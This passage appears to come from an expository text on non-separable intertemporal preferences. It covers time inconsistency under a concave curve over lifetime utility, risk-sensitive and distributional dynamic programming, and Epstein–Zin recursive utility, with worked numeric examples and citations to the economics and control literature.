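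Without risk, α does not affect how a person ranks streams. If one stream has a total of 15 and another a total of 14, every increasing Φ ranks the first higher. At date 2, every increasing Φ likewise ranks streams by their remaining totals, so a person who faces no risk ranks streams as an exponential discounter does and keeps to her plans. Her choices under certainty therefore reveal neither the curvature of Φ nor the time-inconsistency it causes under risk.

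### Nine units of utility

Suppose a person has a square-root curve and does not discount. She receives 9 units of utility at date 1. At date 2 she will choose between 6.5 units for sure and an even chance of 0 or 16, and after that there is nothing more to come. (In the CRRA-CES form with ρ = ½ and α = ¾, she consumes 81 at date 1 and then chooses between 42.25 and an even chance of 0 or 256.)

At date 1, taking the sure amount is worth √15.5 = 3.94 and gambling is worth ½√9 + ½√25 = 4.00, so she plans to gamble. At date 2, she leaves out the 9, which is now in the past, and applies the square root to what remains. The sure amount is now worth √6.5 = 2.55 and the gamble is worth ½√0 + ½√16 = 2.00, so she takes the sure amount.

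| | Value at date 1, with the 9 | Value at date 2, without the 9 | Equivalent sure amount, with the 9 | Equivalent sure amount, without the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 for sure | 3.94 | 2.55 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Even chance of 0 or 16 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 7 | 4 |

On top of 9 units, the gamble is as good as a sure 7, because √(9 + 7) = 4. On its own, it is only as good as a sure 4. The square root is steepest near zero, so losing the gamble hurts her far more if it leaves her with a total of 0 than if it leaves her with 9. At date 2 she chooses as if she had no utility so far, even though she has received all she expected by then.

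The ordinary Bellman equation does two things with expected discounted utility. It takes the expected value in stages, and it separates present utility from the rest. Taking the expected value in stages still works here, because she applies the curve to each possible total before she averages. The separation is what fails. To summarise the future in one number, V₂ = E[Φ(X)], where X is utility at date 2, the equation needs some function G, increasing in its second argument, such that

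E[Φ(9 + X)] = G(9, E[Φ(X)]).

When Φ is linear, G adds 9. With the square root, G would have to turn 2.55 into 3.94 and 2.00 into 4.00, which no increasing function can do. The mistake occurs at date 2, when the procedure keeps the continuation with the higher V₂ and discards the gamble, which is the better plan once the past utility of 9 is included. An exponential Φ avoids this because it turns past utility into a common factor.

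At date 1, she prefers the gamble if she has already received more than 25/6 (about 4.17) units of utility, and the sure amount if she has received less. Her ranking of the two continuations therefore depends on past utility, which violates history independence. The violation is limited, because only the utility she actually received affects her ranking, and branches that chance did not take have no effect.

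Leaving out the 9 amounts to assuming that she received 0, but the zero point of a utility scale is partly a matter of convention. If we subtract 9 from the utility of each date and replace the curve √x with √(x + 18), her ranking at date 1 does not change, because every two-date total falls by 18 and the new curve adds 18 back. But if she applies the new curve at date 2 to what remains, she calculates √(X − 9 + 18) = √(X + 9) and takes the gamble. Two descriptions of the same preferences at date 1 therefore lead to opposite choices at date 2. Applying the formula afresh gives a definite answer only once the modeller has fixed the zero. The CRRA-CES form with positive ρ fixes it by giving zero consumption a utility of zero.

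### Remembering utility already received

The person can keep to her plan if she keeps the 9 in the sum. Let z be the utility she has received before date t, and w her wealth. Without discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

Vₜ(w, z) = max over c of E[Vₜ₊₁(w′, z + u(c))],

where w′ is her wealth at the next date, and after the last date the value is Φ(z). Present utility no longer stands outside the expected value as a separate term. It goes into z, and she applies the curve once, at the very end. In the example, her value at date 2 is the larger of √(z + 6.5) and ½√z + ½√(z + 16). At z = 9 the larger is 4.00, from the gamble, so the equation now finds the right plan.

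This is state augmentation. She has to remember only the running total, whereas some of the rules for spreading good meals over several weekends require the utility of each past date. The method works because at every date she maximises the same thing, the expected value of Φ over her whole life, and learns only which part of that life is already fixed.

With discounting, the weights in the running total z must be tied to calendar dates, so at date t she adds βᵗ⁻¹u(c), always discounting back to date 1. Under expected discounted utility, she could restart the weights at 1 at every date without changing any choice. Here the curve is applied to the sum of z and the remaining discounted utility, so restarting the weights would change the size of the remaining utility relative to z and could change her choices.

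Let β be ½, and suppose that after 9 units at date 1 she can have either 13.5 units for sure at date 2 or an even chance of 0 or 32. Seen from date 1, the sure amount gives √(9 + 6.75) = 3.97 and the gamble gives ½√9 + ½√25 = 4.00, so she prefers the gamble. If at date 2 she still counts the 9 but gives date 2 its full weight, the sure amount gives √22.5 = 4.74 and the gamble gives ½√9 + ½√41 = 4.70, so she switches to the sure amount. She could restore the original proportions by doubling the 9 as well. With a power curve, such as the square root used here, this would preserve her original ranking, but with most other curves the rescaling can change her choice.

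Eden and Van den Heuvel have both built asset-pricing models on preferences that depend on past consumption. In the examples in Eden's *Substitution, Risk Aversion and Asset Prices* (2008), the past has little effect on current portfolio decisions, so including it adds little complexity to the model. Van den Heuvel, writing at the US Federal Reserve Board, uses the CRRA-CES form with 1 − γ in place of ρ. At every date, the consumer maximises the expected value of this utility over her whole life.

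Her attitude to a gamble then depends on how long its effects last. If a gamble changes consumption by the same proportion at every date, her relative risk aversion is α. If it affects only one date, it changes a small part of lifetime utility, and the curve is nearly straight over that small range. With constant consumption, no discounting and n dates, her relative risk aversion toward a one-date gamble is γ + (α − γ)/n, which is 0.87 for γ = 0.75, α = 8 and 60 dates. The distinction matters for shares because, in this model, a year of low growth also lowers consumption in every later year.

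Epstein and Zin objected that such preferences give the distant past too much weight. If β is below 1 and consumption is constant, the earliest dates carry the most weight in the total, so what a person consumed at 20 affects her choices at 60 more than what she consumed at 59. Van den Heuvel replies that this need not hold in a growing economy. If γ is below 1 and growth is fast enough, discounted utility rises from year to year and the past becomes unimportant relative to a long future. With β = 0.998, γ = 0.75 and growth of 1.8% a year, it rises by about 0.25% a year. This therefore holds only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 or β exceeds 1. In the opposite case, where the future is small relative to the accumulated total, correlation aversion gradually fades and the consumer treats new risks much as the additive model predicts. In the 9-unit example, after 100 units instead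 of 9, the gamble is as good as a sure 7.85, close to its average of 8.

When the horizon is very long and growth meets this condition with some margin, the premium on shares depends on α and not on γ. Van den Heuvel finds that α = 8 and γ = 0.75 match the safe interest rate exactly and produce a premium of 3.2%, about half the historical figure. The additive model produces 0.2% under the same test. Raising α to 15.5 matches the full historical premium, but the safe rate is then about one percentage point too low.

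Eden finds a smaller role for the curve. In his 2008 paper, changing it has little effect on predicted asset prices, and both parameters affect the premium. In his 2005 paper, consumption grows by either 0% or 4% between two dates, and raising risk aversion toward bets on wealth from 1 to 10 raises the premium on the market portfolio only from 0.04% to 0.21%. These results differ from Van den Heuvel's partly because a shock in Eden's two-date economy affects half of a lifetime, whereas a shock in Van den Heuvel's model affects all of the remaining lifetime.

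### Planning around a later self

A person who looks only forward cannot make her later self remember, but she can still be sophisticated, in the sense that she can predict what that self will do. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues set out a pair of equations for this from a 2021 book by Björk and co-authors. The equations separate two tasks that the ordinary Bellman equation combines: finding what each later self will choose, and judging those choices by the present self's standards.

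The analysis starts at the last date, T, when the person consumes whatever is best for her then. We write ĉₛ for what she will actually choose at date s, so her choice at T is ĉ_T. Her choice at s depends on her wealth at that date, but not on past utility, which she ignores.

One date earlier, she values a choice c at Φ(u(c) + βu(ĉ_T)), averaged over chance. She therefore needs to know what the last date is worth on top of u(c), and V_T, the last self's own valuation, does not contain that information. The missing piece is an auxiliary function,

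fₜ(w, z, m) = E[Φ(z + the sum of βˢ⁻ᵐu(ĉₛ) over all dates s from t on)].

This is the value of the actual future to someone who starts with z units of utility and counts discounting from date m. The present self can now choose by putting her own utility in the place of z:

Vₜ(w) = max over c of E[fₜ₊₁(w′, u(c), t)].

Once she has found her best choice ĉₜ, she passes the auxiliary function back by one date:

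fₜ(w, z, m) = E[fₜ₊₁(w′, z + βᵗ⁻ᵐu(ĉₜ), m)].

The second equation contains no maximum because the first already determines the choice. The recursion starts from f_T(w, z, m) = Φ(z + βᵀ⁻ᵐu(ĉ_T)). Control theorists call these equations together an extended Bellman system. If Φ is linear, z enters f only as an additive constant, and with exponential discounting the system reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

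Here the extra argument z only helps an earlier self assess a later choice, and the later self acts without it. The running total in the augmented equation was also called z, but it was a fact about her past that changed what she did.

Suppose that the person with 9 units at date 1 can give up 0.2 of them to commit herself to the gamble. If she keeps the choice open, her later self will take the sure amount, so f₂(z) = √(z + 6.5), which is 3.94 at z = 9. If she commits, f₂(z) = ½√z + ½√(z + 16), which is 3.97 at z = 8.8. She therefore commits, and would give up as much as 0.47 units to do so. A naive person would keep the choice open because she expects to take the gamble anyway, for a value of 4.00, but she ends up with a plan worth 3.94. Under the ordinary Bellman equation, committing is also worse, because it gives 8.8 units followed by a value of 2.00, compared with 9 units followed by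 a value of 2.55.

Kihlstrom (2009), in *Risk aversion and the elasticity of substitution in general dynamic portfolio theory*, was the first to apply sophisticated choice to these preferences. He studied an investor over two and three periods, and then an economy with an infinite horizon. He found that when an investor can save only in a risky asset, greater risk aversion makes her save less if her elasticity of substitution is above 1 and more if it is below 1. This is because a more risk-averse investor gives more weight to bad returns. She responds to a poor return by saving less if she is willing to shift consumption between periods, but saves more to protect her later consumption if she is reluctant to shift it.

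Kihlstrom also found that the equity premium depends on both parameters. When consumption growth is independent across periods, his preferences produce a higher premium than additive ones if and only if the elasticity of substitution is lower than in the additive case. In Van den Heuvel's model, the premium depends on α alone, but the consumer takes past consumption into account, and the result holds only in the limit of a very long horizon. Eden's consumers also take past consumption into account, yet both parameters matter in that model, so the treatment of past consumption does not by itself explain the disagreement.

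De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues solve the problem in continuous time for an investor with CRRA-CES preferences who divides her wealth between a safe asset and a stock. Their version of the Bellman equation multiplies present utility by the rate at which f rises with z, because the value of an extra unit of utility now depends on what is still to come. With power functions, each such rate involves another function with a lower exponent, so the solution generally requires an infinite chain of differential equations. The chain is finite when (1 − α)/ρ is a positive whole number.

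The investor keeps a constant share of her wealth in the stock, equal to its expected excess return divided by the product of α and its variance. With an excess return of 7% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, the share is 43.75% for α = 4 and 17.5% for α = 10. It does not depend on ρ. Kihlstrom appears to say that investment depends on both parameters, but his two-period problem has no explicit solution, so it is hard to see how. Her consumption is proportional to her wealth, at a rate that changes with time. For α = 10 and a horizon of 40 years, she spends about 3.7% of her wealth a year in year 5 and 17.8% in year 35.

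An investor with Epstein–Zin utility, a time-consistent alternative, would choose the same share. Consumption is also close. Starting with $1,000 and α = 10, the sophisticated investor consumes on average $36.81 in year 5 and $57.74 in year 35, compared with $37.06 and $56.98 for the Epstein–Zin investor. Average consumption differs by less than 2% at every α and date the paper reports. These inconsistent preferences therefore need not lead to unusual behaviour in a market where the odds never change, once the investor foresees her own choices. The comparison leaves out the plan she would have made at the start, so it does not measure what she loses by being unable to commit to it.

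### Do people dislike correlated outcomes?

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence on the curve in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (2016; final version 2018). In the autumn of 2009, they ran sessions with 413 people, sampled to represent the adult population of Denmark. Estimating the curve requires knowing the subjects' utility for money and their discount rates, so subjects made three sets of choices: between lotteries payable the same day, between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later, and between lotteries that paid out at two dates.

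Each subject made 40 choices of the last kind. The two payments were between two weeks and a year apart, and each was either large or small, for instance 3,850 or 100 kroner. Option A paid the large sum first with probability p, and otherwise the small sum first, so the subject always received one large and one small sum. Option B paid the large sum at both dates with probability p, and otherwise the small sum at both. The probability p rose from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

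A person with additive expected utility should switch from A to B at p = ½, regardless of her discount rate or risk aversion. At that point, both options give her the same chances at each date, and only the correlation between dates differs. A correlation-averse person needs better odds before she switches.

Andersen and colleagues used power functions for u and Φ, with exponents 1 − r and 1 − η respectively. They estimated r at 0.35, the discount rate at 11.4% a year and η at 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval for η from 0.23 to 0.40. Additive utility requires η to be zero. With the 3,850 and 100 kroner prizes and no discounting, these estimates imply that the average subject switches to B at a probability of about 0.58. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.85, whereas inferring it from the same people's risk aversion under the additive model would give 2.21.

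At even odds, Option B with these prizes pays 3,950 kroner on average over the two dates. A subject with the estimated preferences would give up 1,522 kroner of that to avoid the risk, and correlation aversion accounts for 612 of the 1,522. Replacing exponential discounting with either of two other discount functions left the estimates almost unchanged. Correlation aversion also remained when the model dropped expected utility and let subjects weight probabilities unevenly, with η rising to 0.47. About 5% of the sample appeared to be neutral to correlation or to prefer it.

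The subjects received money rather than consumption, so their choices have another possible explanation. The estimates assume that they did not save or borrow to spread the payments out. If they did, Option B only made their total income riskier, and an ordinary risk-averse person with additive utility would also avoid it at even odds. The subjects also made all their choices in one session, so the data cannot show whether they would have forgotten the first payment when the second came due.

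In *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, Rohde and Yu (2022) measured attitudes to correlation between outcomes at different dates without assuming a particular formula for utility or discounting. They separated attitudes to positive correlation, where good outcomes come together, from attitudes to negative correlation, where a good outcome at one date goes with a bad one at the other. The two attitudes can differ if people violate expected utility. On average, their subjects were correlation averse in both cases.

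## Exponential utility of a total reward

In the 9-unit example, the person changed her mind because a loss hurt her more on top of 0 units than on top of 9. With an exponential curve, the 9 units would have made no difference. Let

Φ(x) = −e^(−γx),

where γ is positive and measures her risk aversion. For any past utility z and any uncertain future X,

E[Φ(z + X)] = e^(−γz) · E[Φ(X)].

Past rewards multiply expected utility by a positive factor, so they cannot change how she ranks two continuations. Offered a sure 6.5 or an even chance of 0 or 16, she prefers the gamble if γ is below about 0.048 and the sure amount if it is above, whether or not she counts the 9. The zero point of the utility scale also has no effect, although it determined the later choice under the square root.

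These preferences are still non-separable. In the earlier pair of lotteries, one gives utility of 1 at both dates or 4 at both, and the other gives 1 then 4 or 4 then 1. With γ = 0.1, she values the first the same as a sure total of 4.56 and the second the same as a sure total of 5, so she is correlation averse. Yet she can ignore past rewards and still keep to her plan. The drawback is that her attitude to a gamble must be the same whether she has accumulated 9 units or 9,000.

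### The multiplicative Bellman equation

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, brought this curve into control theory. In a Markov decision process, a system is in some state at each date, and the person chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, and she receives a reward, which may be money or utility, on the way there. She maximises the certainty equivalent of her total reward X,

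CE(X) = −(1/γ) ln E[e^(−γX)].

Howard and Matheson assumed that adding the same amount to every prize in a lottery raises its certainty equivalent by that amount. Only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.

To maximise CE(X), she has to make E[e^(−γX)] as small as possible. Let Wₜ(s) be the smallest value she can reach from state s at date t. Suppose she chooses action a, receives r, moves to state s′ and then collects X′ over the remaining dates. Since e^(−γ(r+X′)) = e^(−γr) · e^(−γX′) and the first factor is positive, the best continuation from s′ is the one that makes E[e^(−γX′)] smallest, whatever r was. That smallest value is Wₜ₊₁(s′). Averaging over the possible next states gives

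Wₜ(s) = min over a of Σ p(s′|s, a) · e^(−γr) · Wₜ₊₁(s′),

where the sum runs over s′, p is the probability of reaching it, and W is 1 after the last date. This is a Bellman equation in which rewards multiply instead of adding. If we write Vₜ for −(1/γ) ln Wₜ, it becomes

Vₜ(s) = max over a of CE(r + Vₜ₊₁(s′)).

When γ is small, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus γ/2 times the variance, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) note in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*. For an equal chance of 0 or 3 and γ = 0.1, the exact value is 1.3879 and the approximation is 1.3875. Exponential utility can therefore approximate a mild aversion to variance while still allowing backward induction.

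Howard and Matheson also treated processes that run indefinitely. If the person follows the same rule at every date, the numbers p · e^(−γr) form a fixed matrix, and each further date multiplies W by that matrix. In the long run, this changes W by a factor of λ per date, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, so the certainty equivalent grows by −(1/γ) ln λ per date. They gave a procedure for finding the rule that makes the certainty equivalent grow fastest. The procedure assumes that, under any rule, the system can get from every state to every other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period.

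### What discounting changes

Now suppose she discounts, so that the total is r₁ + βr₂ + β²r₃ + …. Past reward still factors out. But a reward k dates ahead enters the exponent as γβᵏr, so today she treats a gamble at that date as if her risk aversion were γβᵏ. If she restarts the discounting when that date arrives, her risk aversion to the gamble is γ.

Let γ = 1 and β = ½, and suppose that at the next date she can have either 0.9 for sure or an even chance of 0 or 3. Today, the sure amount is worth 0.45. The gamble gives 0 or 1.5 in today's units and is worth −ln(½ + ½e^(−1.5)) = 0.49, so she plans to gamble. When the next date comes, the sure amount is worth 0.90 and the gamble is worth −ln(½ + ½e^(−3)) = 0.64, so she takes the sure amount.

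| Dates until the gamble | Risk aversion she applies to it | Sure amount, paid on the same date, that is as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | ½ | 0.98 |
| 2 | ¼ | 1.23 |
| 3 | ⅛ | 1.36 |

The further in the future the gamble is, the closer her valuation is to its average of 1.5. If she foresees her change of mind, she would give up about 0.04 units today to commit herself to gambling.

An exponential with risk aversion ½ gives a forward-looking ranking at date 2 that agrees with her date-1 ranking in every case, which was impossible under the square-root curve. She departs from her plan because she uses risk aversion 1 instead. Like Strotz's planner, she measures time from the present, though she would need to measure it from a fixed calendar date to follow her plan.

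### A plan that depends on the date

The remedy is to let risk aversion fall with the calendar, from γ at date 1 to γβ at date 2 and γβ² at date 3. If the state and action fix the present reward, the Bellman equation becomes

vₜ(s) = max over a of r(s, a) + β · CEₜ₊₁(vₜ₊₁(s′)),

where CEₜ₊₁ uses risk aversion γβᵗ. In the example, v₁ is half of the larger of 0.90 and 0.98, which is 0.49, so the equation finds the original plan. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write an equivalent equation with the current discount weight as an extra state variable. This is state augmentation, but the added variable is only a clock. The person has to know the date and can forget what she has received.

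Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the best plan under this criterion may require different rules at different dates, even if the process never changes. In an example of his that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work out, a person chooses between two gambles at every second date, again with γ = 1 and β = ½. Measured in units of the date of choice, the bold gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The cautious one pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.4.

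At date 1, the bold gamble is worth 0.67 and the cautious one 1.10. Seen from date 1, her risk aversion at date 3 is only ¼, and the bold gamble is worth 1.52 and the cautious one 1.26 in date-3 units. The best plan is therefore to choose the cautious gamble once and the bold one from then on. But if she applies the formula afresh at date 3, she faces the same problem as at date 1. She chooses the cautious gamble again and postpones the bold one to the next choice, so she never takes it. By the date-1 ranking, the plan is worth 1.64 and her actual behaviour 1.53. Foresight would not help her, because her present choice does not affect the later gambles.

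Jaquette's abstract describes the underlying interpretation of the decision process as "not sequential", which fits a person who settles the whole plan at the start. He proved that, with finitely many states, some optimal plan eventually uses the same rule at every date. Distant risks matter so little that this rule is also optimal for a risk-neutral person. Chung and Sobel extended the analysis in 1987. In *Controlled Markov chains with discounted risk-sensitive criteria*, Avila-Godoy, Brau and Fernandez-Gaucherand (1997) credit them and others with the optimality equation for finitely many states and a method for solving it by repeated approximation.

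Some researchers, such as Liu and Koenig (2005) in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, leave out discounting instead. They do this partly because discounting represents interest on investments, and many things at stake in planning, such as human life, earn no interest. Without discounting, if rewards are all nonnegative or all nonpositive, at least one optimal plan uses the same rule at every date.

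However, the expected utility of the total reward may then not be finite. In one of Liu and Koenig's examples, each attempt to reach a goal has a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability ½, so the average total reward is only −2. With utility −(½)ˣ for a total reward of x, needing t attempts gives utility −2ᵗ and has probability (½)ᵗ. Every possible t therefore contributes −1, and the expected utility is minus infinity. It is also minus infinity if each attempt has a reward of −2. The criterion therefore ranks the two methods equally, although the first is better for any number of attempts.

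### The only objectives that work without memory

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that, without discounting, exponential utility and expected value are the only continuous objectives that allow backward planning in every problem. An objective here is any functional, meaning a rule that gives a score to each probability distribution of total reward. Examples include expected utilities, the median and the average of the worst outcomes.

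The backward procedure they study keeps as much information about the future as possible. Starting from the last date, it records the complete distribution of future reward for each action in each state. It then selects the action whose distribution has the highest s and passes that distribution to the previous date. They call s "Bellman optimizable" if this procedure achieves the highest possible s from every state and date, in every decision process with finitely many states, actions and dates.

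The theorem requires s to be continuous in the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between corresponding quantiles of two distributions. Leaving aside an s that scores everything the same, any continuous Bellman optimizable s ranks distributions of the total R in the same way as

(1/λ) ln E[e^(λR)]

for some number λ, or as E[R], which is the limit as λ goes to 0. A negative λ means aversion to risk, with γ = −λ, and a positive one means a liking for it.

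The proof first derives two properties by constructing small decision problems in which the procedure would otherwise fail.

- **Independence.** If s ranks one distribution above another, mixing both in the same proportion with a third must not reverse the order. Otherwise, let chance lead either to a choice between the first two or directly to the third. The procedure selects the distribution that looks better at the choice, which is the wrong one from the start.
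- **Translation.** Adding the same sure amount to both distributions must not reverse their order. Otherwise, let the person receive that amount just before she chooses.

The square root violates translation, as the 9-unit example shows, and the median violates independence. A sure 1 has a higher median than a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise. But if there is also a 40% chance that she receives 10 without having to choose, the median of the total is 1 with the sure amount and 10 with the gamble. Together, translation and independence make rankings of total reward independent of history, because translation rules out any influence from reward already received and independence rules out any influence from branches that chance did not take.

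Continuity and independence allow the use of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by which s must rank distributions by E[f(R)] for some function f. This f is continuous and monotonic, and an approximation argument lets the proof treat it as twice differentiable. Let φ(h) be the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of 0 or h. By translation, the two remain equally good after any amount x is added to both:

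½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0, where φ is 0 and its slope is ½, gives

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) · f′(x).

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore the same at every x. If it is zero, f is a straight line, and otherwise f is an exponential.

Backward calculation can still evaluate a fixed plan by other criteria. For example, if r is known, the mean square of r + X is r² + 2rE[X] + E[X²], which can be computed from the next date's mean and mean square. Choosing the best plan is harder, because one must settle on a single action at each state without knowing what came earlier.

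Discounting makes the translation condition stricter. The order of two distributions must stay the same when every outcome is multiplied by β, as well as when a constant is added. Marthe and colleagues note that exponential utility does not satisfy this condition, as the choice between 0.9 and the gamble illustrates. Among smooth expected utilities, only the expected value satisfies it.

### Tracking a stock of past reward

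Since the procedure already keeps the whole distribution of future reward, more information about the future cannot enlarge the class of objectives. Information about the past can. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a "stock" to the state. After each reward, they update it by

new stock = (old stock + reward)/β.

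Without discounting, the stock is the running total used earlier for past utility. Dividing by β keeps past and future in the same units, as doubling the 9 units did in the earlier example with β = ½. For each pair of state and stock, the procedure selects the action with the best distribution of stock plus future reward.

The method works over a finite horizon if the objective meets two conditions. First, if one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain so when the starting point is random. Second, multiplying every outcome by the discount factor β must not reverse a ranking. If an objective violates either condition, the method fails in some problem. Every expected utility meets the first condition, and the second holds trivially without discounting, so the method can maximise any undiscounted expected utility over a finite horizon.

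With discounting, the second condition holds only if f(βx) is a weighted average of f(x) and f(0), with the same weights at every x. The square root qualifies, because √(βx) = √β · √x. The exponential does not, so this stock cannot handle it with discounting, even though it was the only curved function that needed no memory without discounting.

With an infinite discounted horizon, a procedure that looks one step ahead may also postpone a reward forever. Suppose a person can stop and receive 1, or wait and receive nothing, and wants to maximize the probability that her total is positive. Waiting one more date doesn't lower this probability, since she can still stop later. The procedure may therefore choose to wait at every date, and she never receives anything. Ávila Pires and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring s to be Lipschitz, which means that its values at two distributions differ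 by at most a fixed multiple L of the Wasserstein distance between them. After n rounds of calculation, the value then falls short of the best attainable by at most a constant times L · βⁿ.

| Objective | Finite horizon, no discounting | Finite horizon, discounting | Infinite horizon, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total, or expected distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected square root, or expected squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
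| Probability of exceeding a target | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Can fail | Can fail |

The initial stock sets the target. Suppose each apple a person collects gives a reward of 1, and she wants her stock plus future reward to end as close to zero as possible. With an initial stock of −3, she collects three apples. The expected shortfall below a target also belongs in the first row, so the method is useful for some objectives concerned with the worst outcomes.

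Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a method that removes some of these limits by tracking a different pair of extra variables, the past reward discounted to the first date and the current discount weight. With bounded rewards and some continuity conditions, it finds the best plan for an increasing concave utility even over an infinite horizon. For exponential utility, it needs only the discount weight, which is the clock in Jaquette's problem. However, Marthe and colleagues say that algorithms that add a continuous variable need much more computation in practice.

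For most expected utilities, one can track the stock instead of whole distributions. Without discounting, one can redefine the reward at each date as the change in f(stock). These changes add up to f of the final total minus f of the initial stock, so ordinary dynamic programming can maximise their expected sum. In the 9-unit example, the sure amount adds √15.5 − √9 ≈ 0.94 and the gamble adds 0 or 2, an average of 1, so the person gambles as she planned.

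Distributional dynamic programming goes further mainly for objectives that are not expected utilities, though it can also handle some expected utilities for which extreme rewards leave the redefined reward without a finite average. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of a rule that scores a plan 1 if it has no chance of a negative total and 0 otherwise. Adding the same small chance of a loss to two plans makes both score 0, even if their scores differed before. No expected utility would do this. Over a finite horizon, distributional dynamic programming can still find the best plan under this rule.

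Nobody knows whether it can do so for any such objective over an infinite discounted horizon. An example would have to violate the Lipschitz requirement, because every functional that meets both that requirement and the first condition is an expected utility. Nobody has established whether the Lipschitz requirement is necessary. It is also unknown whether a best distribution of total reward always exists in this setting, or whether plans can only approach the highest score without reaching it.

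## Recursive utility: non-separable and still consistent

In the 9-unit example, the Bellman equation needed a function G that turned the value of the continuation into the value of the whole plan, and under the square root no such function existed. One way out is to start from G. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, characterised preferences that work like this. The person values a plan from its last date backward, using

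Uₜ = G(cₜ, E[Uₜ₊₁]),

where G is strictly increasing in its second argument. Expected discounted utility is the case G(c, x) = u(c) + βx. If G is curved in x, the preferences are in general no longer separable. Utility is called recursive when it depends, as here, only on present consumption and the value of the continuation.

Most applied work uses a version due to Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, and to Weil. With the letters of the CRRA-CES form, it is

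Vₜ = (cₜ^ρ + βM^ρ)^(1/ρ), where M = (E[Vₜ₊₁^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α)),

and V at the last date is simply consumption. M is the certainty equivalent of the continuation, which the person computes with relative risk aversion α. The parameter ρ now governs the trade-off between present consumption and M, and β is again the discount factor. (Many papers also multiply cₜ^ρ by 1 − β, so that a constant stream is worth its own level.)

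The parameters are again ρ = ½ and α = ¾, with no discounting. The person consumes 81 at date 1 and then chooses between a sure 42.25 and an even chance of 0 or 256. The certainty equivalent of the gamble is (½ × 0 + ½ × 4)⁴ = 16. At date 1, the plan with the sure amount is worth (9 + 6.5)² = 240.25 and the plan with the gamble is worth (9 + 4)² = 169. She therefore plans to take the sure amount, and at date 2 she still prefers it because 42.25 exceeds 16. With the same parameters, the person who applied a curve to her lifetime total planned to gamble and then changed her mind.

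### Why backward induction works

Bellman's principle holds if a better continuation always makes the whole plan better. Suppose the person switches to a continuation with a higher V at a node that her plan reaches with positive probability. V stays the same at the other nodes of that date, so M rises at the node just before it. V is strictly increasing in M, so V rises there too. By the same reasoning, V rises at each earlier node on the path back to date 1, so the whole plan is better.

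She can therefore solve her problem with

Vₜ(w) = max over c of (c^ρ + βM(Vₜ₊₁(w′))^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The proof doesn't assume that utilities add up across dates. It requires V to rise strictly with the value of each continuation, whatever happened earlier and whatever might have happened on other branches. The person can therefore ignore the past, and wealth is the only state variable. With an infinite horizon there is no last date to start from, so one must first show that the recursion has a solution. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities* (Borovička and Stachurski, 2017) gives the conditions for a class of these models.

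The earlier pair of lotteries over utilities of 1 and 4 shows that these preferences are non-separable. If the person learns the whole outcome before date 1, she values the lottery that gives the same utility at both dates as much as a sure total of 4.5, and the other as much as a sure total of 5.

### Separating risk from substitution

If there is no risk, M is the value at the next date, and α drops out of the formula. She then ranks streams by the discounted sum of c^ρ, so her choices depend only on ρ and β. Raising α lowers M for every risky continuation and leaves the values of riskless streams unchanged. As before, α = 1 − ρ gives expected discounted utility.

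The curve on lifetime utility also separated the two attitudes, but it required the person to remember past utility or accept that she would change her plans. Recursive utility requires neither, which helps to explain its wide use. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, lists applications to asset prices, precautionary saving, business cycles, climate change and fiscal policy. In Bansal and Yaron's (2004) model of share prices, the typical investor has relative risk aversion of 7.5 or 10 and an elasticity of substitution of 1.5. Under the additive model, risk aversion of 10 would imply an elasticity of 0.1.

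### A coin tossed early or late

A drawback of this flexibility is that the person cares when she learns the outcome of a risk, even if she can do nothing with the news. Suppose she consumes 81 at date 1 and 81 at date 2, and a coin toss decides whether she consumes 0 or 256 at date 3. The toss can take place just before date 2 or just before date 3. As before, ρ = ½ and α = ¾. For simplicity, we measure consumption by √c, so she receives 9, then 9, then 0 or 16.

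With the late toss, she faces an even chance of 0 or 16 from date 2 onward. She values it at (½√0 + ½√16)² = 4, so the plan is worth 9 + 9 + 4 = 22. With the early toss, she enters date 2 knowing that 9 or 25 units lie ahead. From date 1 that prospect is worth (½√9 + ½√25)² = 16, so the plan is worth 9 + 16 = 25. She would give up 22.6% of her consumption at every date to have the early toss, because this loss would multiply each amount of utility by 0.88 and reduce the plan's value from 25 to 22.

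If the toss is late, she has already had her date-2 consumption, so it can't cushion a bad result, and the gamble is worth 4. If the toss is early, she still has that consumption to come, and on top of 9 units the gamble is worth 7. The person in the original 9-unit example made the same two valuations, one at each date, and so changed her mind. The person here already uses the lower valuation at date 1 if the toss will be late.

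| Risk aversion α | Early toss | Late toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 | 29.3 |
| ½ | 26 | 26 |
| ¾ | 25 | 22 |

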